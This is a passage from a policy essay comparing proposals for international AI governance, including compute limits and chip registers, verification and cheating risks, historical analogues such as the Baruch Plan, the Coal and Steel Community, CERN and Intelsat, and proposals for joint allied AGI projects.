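The most worrying clusters have between about 100 and a few thousand chips. They could break the limit within a year but might escape notice. Police could look for them in sales records, but smuggled chips would not appear there. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 to a million H100s have already reached China illegally. The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic because, under the draft's own search timetable, countries are not expected to register clusters as small as 16 chips until the second year.

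A country could also break the limit openly with chips it had declared. With 100,000 of them, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, in 29 days. Inspectors would notice almost immediately, but other governments would have less than a month to stop it. If countries had destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because it would also end the safe uses of AI.

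### Better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶/3ⁿ in n years, which drops below the 10²⁴ limit after about 4.2 years.

The limit on unregistered chips would weaken just as fast. Training that takes 16 chips five years today would take the same chips about 67 days after three more years of progress, because it would need 27 times fewer operations. To offset this, the agreement would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single chip would be too many.

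Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. The agreement's director could lower the limits immediately after such a discovery, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

This is the main reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed yearly progress from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the hundredfold margin would last about 25 years instead of four. But research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach.

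The draft is also partly out of date. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. This autumn, METR found that AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would also have to control what companies do with models they have already trained, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive inspections.

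### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

Belfield would let frontier training continue under supervision. Each country would first regulate its own developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before any very large training run. An International AI Agency would then check these national systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites. A Secure Chips Agreement, his version of the NPT, would allow only countries that passed the agency's checks to import the most advanced chips. (He also proposes an allied AI project, which the next section covers.)

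Rewarding members with chips resembles the trade limits in the ozone treaty, and it also depends on how much outsiders need what they would be denied. Suppose a country values imported chips at 10 and puts the burden of inspections at 3. It gains 7 by joining. If it can make chips that are 80 per cent as good, joining adds only 2, which is less than the burden of inspections, so it stays out. The offer should therefore appeal strongly to countries without a chip industry, and less and less to China as its own chips improve.

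Belfield assumes that the best models will continue to need huge amounts of compute, and says his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need. His proposals are less strict than MIRI's draft and would probably attract more governments, but they would protect people only if the agency could recognise a dangerous training run before it finished.

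### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other's.

The two governments would first trace existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, which are easy to find, and the governments would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate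 that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

To keep the agreement going without relying on trust, the plan would have each country put its newest computers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, includes "mutually assured compute destruction" among the ideas that people will remember from the plan. A government that broke the deal would lose the computers it needed to profit from doing so. This lowers the gain from racing alone in Askell and colleagues' inequality, so it could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. The arrangement would also create a new danger in a crisis, for example over Taiwan, because either government might be tempted to destroy the other's computers first.

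Hidden chips would have different effects under Plan A and MIRI's draft. Suppose the world has chips equal to 20 million H100s, and 1.5 per cent of them stay hidden. Those 300,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. They would need 210 megawatts, so a cheat would probably have to scatter them over many sites, which would make training slower and harder. Under Plan A, the open projects would have about 66 times as much compute and would keep improving, so Rodriguez and Cox argue that a secret project could not keep up. Under MIRI's draft, no one else would be advancing, so even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

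However, Plan A lets researchers publish their methods. One reader of the project's announcement objected that somebody might then discover an algorithm that needs hardly any chips. One of the scenario's writers replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A second reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. Another participant would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

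*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains a lot about making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions. If auditors reported that a Chinese model was behaving suspiciously and China said it was safe, both sides would have the same evidence but still need a way to decide whether training should continue. MIRI's draft lets either country's inspectors refuse permission for medium-sized runs. That rule is clear, but it would also let one government obstruct the other's companies for commercial reasons.

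### Secrecy, power and lost benefits

Inspections could expose secrets. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a French company planning a medium-sized run would have to open its training code and data to inspection, and the United States and China would both receive information about the run. Inspectors could not take data away, and military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That would reassure generals, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at a military site.

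Belfield describes one way to reveal less. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared run cannot answer in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so the method works well for chips that should be idle but does not show what a busy chip is doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has recommended that government and industry build testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre to develop better methods.

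A compute agreement would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide what AI the rest of the world could build, and officials would monitor scientists whose work might be dangerous. Companies that already owned powerful models could keep selling them, while new competitors could not legally train anything similar. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, governments would acquire these powers long before anyone needed protection from it.

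The last drawback of a halt is losing what better AI could have done in the meantime. Suppose a halt would reduce the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, and if better AI could have prevented a tenth of these deaths, the halt would lead to 6 million more deaths a year. The halt would then be worth keeping for up to 67 years. If it reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth keeping for 16 months. The calculation leaves out future generations and every benefit of AI except longer lives, but it shows why people who disagree about the size of the risk disagree so strongly about a halt.

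### Small steps or a single bargain?

Both MIRI and Belfield describe reaching an agreement in stages. In MIRI's example, the United States and China begin by tracking chips and developing monitoring technology. They then set up secure communications, tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits while testing inspections. The hotline the two countries promised in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but they have not announced any exchange of data centre locations.

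Belfield would start with a unique number for every advanced chip and a register of owners, followed by random audits. He expects these institutions to create their own pressure to close loopholes, a form of spillover. Nuclear arms control partly supports this expectation. Negotiators reused inspection methods from one treaty to the next, but their governments did not become steadily more willing to accept limits.

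| Step | What it provides if progress stops there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Evidence of smuggling and a rough idea of each country's computing power | Countries may leave chips out |
| Declared data centres | A list to compare with satellite images and electricity use | It also tells an enemy what to attack |
| Trial inspections | Tested equipment and practice in protecting secrets | Countries choose which sites to open |
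| Limits on training | Slower progress among members | Outsiders and cheats may overtake them |

Even governments that never want a limit have good reason to take the first three steps. For example, a register would help the United States enforce its export controls, and IFP supports verification research but also wants to extend the American lead.

Agreeing on the limit itself is a separate problem, because the United States and China would have to settle who will be ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments and that access to chips matters most. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* observes that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead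 would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections cannot resolve this conflict, so the two governments would eventually need a political bargain, perhaps with concessions on trade or security.

They could still make that bargain easier by starting with a freeze at the size of the largest existing training run, as SALT I did with missile launchers. A freeze would restrict developers little at first but more each year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that frontier training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 13.5-fold a year. A freeze would leave only the threefold improvement, so developers would need about 2.4 years to make the progress that now takes one. China would benefit more at first, because it could keep increasing the size of its training runs until they reached the limit.

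A limit that covered too few countries would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, they might gain a couple of years. That time would be valuable only if they used it to bring in other countries or make real progress on safety.

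The register should come well before any limit, because a government that expects a limit soon has a reason to hide chips before they are counted. Scher and colleagues think there are probably no large secret government data centres yet. If the United States and China exchanged records of past chip sales now, each would have a baseline that the other would find hard to falsify later.

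## A joint AI project

In a joint project, rival developers would build their most advanced models together under shared control. This is the deepest form of cooperation among the four target states because each developer gives up the ability to go ahead alone. Under a compute limit, each keeps its own staff, plans and models. The boldest attempt to share a dangerous technology in this way came less than a year after the first atomic bombs.

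### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors alone could not keep nuclear energy peaceful. If a country could lawfully run a plant that made bomb material, inspectors would have to prove that it was diverting some of it to weapons. The group therefore wanted an international authority to control the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any nationally run plant of that kind would then be a violation, so inspectors would only have to find it.

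The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out inspection.

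Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its roughly nine bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August. Splitting the bargain into small stages would have helped only partly, because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

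In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either government expected the other to accept its offer.

An international AI developer would face the same dispute. American companies would not want to hand over their best models before inspectors had searched China for secret projects, and China would not want to open its data centres while American companies still had those models. But the Acheson–Lilienthal idea is still attractive for AI because, if only one organisation may carry out very large training runs, inspectors who find such a run elsewhere do not have to judge how dangerous it is.

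### Coal, steel and spillover

The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, started more narrowly in May 1950 by proposing to put French and German coal and steel, the raw materials of war, under a common authority. In April 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community. Companies kept their mines and steelworks, but a nine-member High Authority could tax them, forbid unfair prices and fine those that broke the rules. Because members shared regulation but not ownership, they committed to much less than the Baruch Plan would have required.

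The political scientist Ernst Haas built his theory of spillover on this case in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). He argued that a common market in one industry works badly while related sectors stay national. For example, railways treated a shipment across a border as two journeys and charged the higher rate for the first stretch twice, so foreign coal cost more even without a tariff. In 1955, the members agreed to end the practice, which extended their cooperation from coal to transport.

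Haas also described a political mechanism. Companies, trade unions and parties learned to take their demands to the High Authority, and some of its early opponents, including the German Social Democrats, came to favour further integration. In 1957, the same six countries founded the European Economic Community, a common market for most goods, and Euratom, a community for nuclear energy.

The six failed to extend their cooperation from coal to defence. They signed a treaty in 1952 to merge their armed forces into a European Defence Community, but in August 1954 the French parliament voted 319 to 264 not to take it up. Even in coal, governments protected their own power on important decisions. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the governments refused.

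A larger crisis came in 1965. The European Commission, which ran the Economic Community, proposed giving the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over how to spend it. Majority voting was also due to cover more subjects from 1966. President Charles de Gaulle opposed both changes and kept French ministers away from the Community's main meetings for about seven months. The other member states brought France back by accepting, in practice, that a government could insist on unanimity when it thought a vital interest was at stake. Majority votes stayed rare for nearly two decades.

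By the late 1960s, the evidence had led Haas to admit that he had underestimated nationalist leaders such as de Gaulle, and in 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. That verdict was probably too gloomy, since member states brought back majority voting for much of the common market in 1986. Spillover did happen in Europe, but in bursts, and it worked far better for trade than for defence.

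AI is valuable for both. A stronger ally also protected all six founders, an advantage the United States and China lack. France could risk letting German steelworks recover partly because American troops were stationed in Germany.

### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, because particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. The laboratory publishes its results and does no military work. Belfield points out that members fund each new accelerator separately, so they could raise their investment gradually as earlier machines succeeded. But he thinks CERN is a misleading model for AI, because its members have few military or commercial secrets to lose, while a frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

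Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, prefers the example of a satellite company. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries.

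Members invested in Intelsat, paid to use it, and received a return on their capital and free access to its inventions. Votes depended on expected use. The United States had 60.1 per cent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

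The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the 1964 agreement promised negotiations on a permanent agreement. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself. The satellites had reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

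Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country may share a profitable technology for political reasons, but weaker evidence that it would share AI. Intelsat's members did not have to share their most sensitive uses of satellites, because armed forces set up their own systems. Forethought acknowledges that the military value of AGI would make information harder to share, and adds that if the American lead in AI is growing, the United States has less reason to give up later influence for a quick agreement.

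### Proposals for a joint AI developer

Belfield's version is a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and the United States kept control. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI project, allies would contribute resources the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, and British and Canadian researchers. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable.

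Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat in more detail, though its author calls it work in progress. The project's nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make China more likely to join later.

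Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), where they propose that one international organisation be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

| | Allied partnership | "Intelsat for AGI" | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Nine founders; other countries and companies can buy shares | Any country that signs |
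| **Decisions** | The United States decides after consulting the others | Votes follow shares, with extra conditions for major decisions | The members decide together |
| **Security** | Computers in the United States, guarded by American agencies | Model weights split among founders; half the data centres outside the United States | A single, highly secure organisation |
| **Benefits** | Members get access to the models | Members get profits; cooperative outsiders get some shares and cheap access | Members share them fairly |
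| **Other frontier developers** | Gradually join the project | Banned within member countries | Banned everywhere |

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. The United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founders, so four founders could block them.

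The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to win the vote alone. The founders' approval would then be the only real limit on the United States.

Forethought also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. The leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres, and nobody could decrypt the stored model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The encryption would protect a model in storage better than one in use. A data centre has to decrypt the weights in some form to run the model, so the host country might be able to capture a working copy unless the chips themselves prevented it. The off switch would help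 only if an ally were brave enough to use it on American computers during a crisis.

The timing is a further weakness. Forethought's draft treaty would last until five years after the project builds AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner, and a permanent agreement would then replace it. With Intelsat, America's allies could wait for better terms because a satellite system gave the Americans no lasting power over them. But an AGI project would make its most important decisions during the temporary period, after which the leading country might have no need to renegotiate.

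Belfield's plan is easier to start. The partners would agree on a pilot, use it to train one frontier model, and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. Private developers would join only if the project was going well. Its security rules would still be a shock to them. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting, ask permission to attend foreign conferences and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects rules like these to slow research and drive some people away.

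### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A merger could also begin with one company stepping aside. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

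The idea is good because a company that expects to help the winner has less reason to cut corners at the end. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to winning, and a company confident in its own work will seldom conclude that a rival is about to win. The charter also doesn't say what the rival would have to do in return. If OpenAI gave its chips and staff to a competitor that carried on at full speed, the race might end with less caution than before.

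It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, Altman left it out of *Our principles* (2026), which sets out five principles for OpenAI. He wrote only that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter was still on the company's website in August. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that its for-profit company would publish the charter. Even Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists the promise as one that survived it.

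However, a duty to publish a promise is weaker than a duty to keep it. OpenAI would make the clause more credible by letting an outside evaluator decide when a rival had met the condition. The clause would be even more useful if Anthropic and Google made the same promise in return, since a company gives up less by agreeing to help the winner if it might be the winner.

### Little movement by late 2026

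By early December 2026, no group of governments had founded a joint project to build frontier models. The best-known official proposal was for a national project. Katzke and Futerman note that in November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI.

American companies were cooperating more, but not on a joint project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, called for linked national and international standards, common measurements and American leadership. Under that proposal, each company would still develop its own models.

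OpenAI has also defended rivalry itself, writing in its November essay on human control that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In the same essay, OpenAI proposed common limits on superintelligence but, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, named nobody to enforce them. A merger would be hard for personal reasons too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the deep split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

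### Would merging make AI safer?

A merger would end the race among its members and leave fewer places where something could go wrong. Suppose three developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A single project would be safer as long as its risk was below that.

Pooling resources could also give developers more time. If three equal companies combined their chips, they could do a training run three times as large. At the rate of progress in the previous section, where effective computing power grows about 13.5-fold a year, a threefold increase equals about five months of progress. The project could spend those months on testing without losing ground to outsiders. Forethought highly values being able to pause for even a few months at a time, and would accept getting AGI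 earlier in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

But outsiders would respond. If China doubled the size of its training runs, it would regain about three of the five months. If the project used its pooled chips to go faster and never paused, everyone would end up with more capable AI without any extra time to make it safe.

The project might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman warn that rivals may attack a superintelligence project before it is complete unless they do not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or they believe they can still win. A partnership of nine governments could hardly stay secret. The larger its lead, the less hope its rivals would have of catching up, so the clear lead that supporters want could make a rival more desperate.

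Belfield replies that a country would find it harder to plan a surprise attack if it first had to persuade its allies. The project could also show outsiders some of its risk assessments and the dates of its training runs. This should reassure a government that fears a sudden attack. It would do less to reassure one that fears falling behind permanently, and Belfield's project would deliberately keep China behind.

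Forethought would offer outsiders a small share of the profits. If every country qualified for the 10 per cent set aside, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project. It could buy more, and it would get cheap access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. That might satisfy a country with no hope of building frontier AI, but China already builds models not far behind the best.

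Merging would also concentrate power. Today, customers can leave a developer they distrust, staff can move to a competitor, and a government can step in if a company becomes too powerful. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* suggests that foreign governments could restrain a single leading country by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain because it might include every important supplier and leave fewer countries outside to object.

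Supporters can reply that the members would restrain one another, and that a national project or a victorious company would be worse. Belfield rates an allied project better than both on legitimacy, safety and the risk of misuse, but ranks it last on feasibility. His comparison seems fair if the alternative is one dominant company or country. It is less convincing while several developers are closely matched, because a merger would remove existing checks.

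Independent testing would suffer too. Governments that had put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project would not be impartial judges of whether to stop it. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, when its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A joint AI project would need a similar separation from the start, with evaluators whom its managers could not dismiss.

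The project would also have to protect its secrets. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multinational project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave the Soviets some of its most important secrets. But Belfield points out that several of the other Soviet spies were Americans. Excluding allies would reduce the risk of theft but not eliminate it, and AI companies competing separately are hardly secure either.

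### Could shared research grow into a merger?

Developers could begin with a shared laboratory for safety research or a secure building where they test one another's models. Haas's theory predicts some pressure to go further. Researchers in the laboratory would soon find that they could learn little about new models from old ones, so they would ask for recent models, then for training records, and eventually for enough chips to train models of their own. By then, the laboratory would resemble Belfield's pilot project.

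Members could also relieve the pressure by letting the laboratory fall behind. This is roughly what happened to Euratom. Its members paid for two five-year research programmes, but France and West Germany increasingly preferred to support their own reactor industries. After 1967, the members could not agree on a third programme and funded the research a year at a time. As satellites became more useful, Intelsat faced similar competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

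Rising commercial value makes a merger harder if companies are optimistic about winning. Suppose three companies put their own chances of winning the AI race at 50, 45 and 40 per cent. These add up to 135 per cent, so at least one company is overconfident. All three accept that the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves no prize, and that merging would cut this to 5 per cent. The shares they expect from racing add up to 1.35 × 0.8, or 108 per cent, of the prize. A merger would have an expected value of only 95 per cent of the prize, so no way of dividing it would satisfy all three.

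Saving money could still give the companies a reason to merge while the prize was small. Suppose a merger saved $10 billion by ending duplicate training runs. With a prize of $50 billion, the companies would expect a total of $54 billion from racing and $57.5 billion from merging, so they could find terms that suited everyone. With a prize of $1,000 billion, they would expect $1,080 billion from racing and only $960 billion from merging. CERN is at the other extreme, since its members share a large cost and have no commercial prize to compete for.

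Growing danger has the opposite effect. If the same companies came to believe the race had more than about a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, they would do better to merge, however large the prize. More capable models raise both the prize and the danger, so nobody can say in advance which will have more influence. So far the prize seems to have had more, judging by OpenAI's weaker language about helping rivals.

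Companies are therefore unlikely to drift into a merger through shared research, and competition law would make it hard for them to arrange one privately. Governments founded the Coal and Steel Community, CERN and Intelsat, and a joint AI project would probably need governments too. Governments are most likely to attempt one after a serious accident or a sudden advance, when there would be little time to design it. Forethought wants detailed plans ready in advance. A shared testing centre would also save time, because it would already have a secure building, vetted staff from several countries and rules for handling one another's models.
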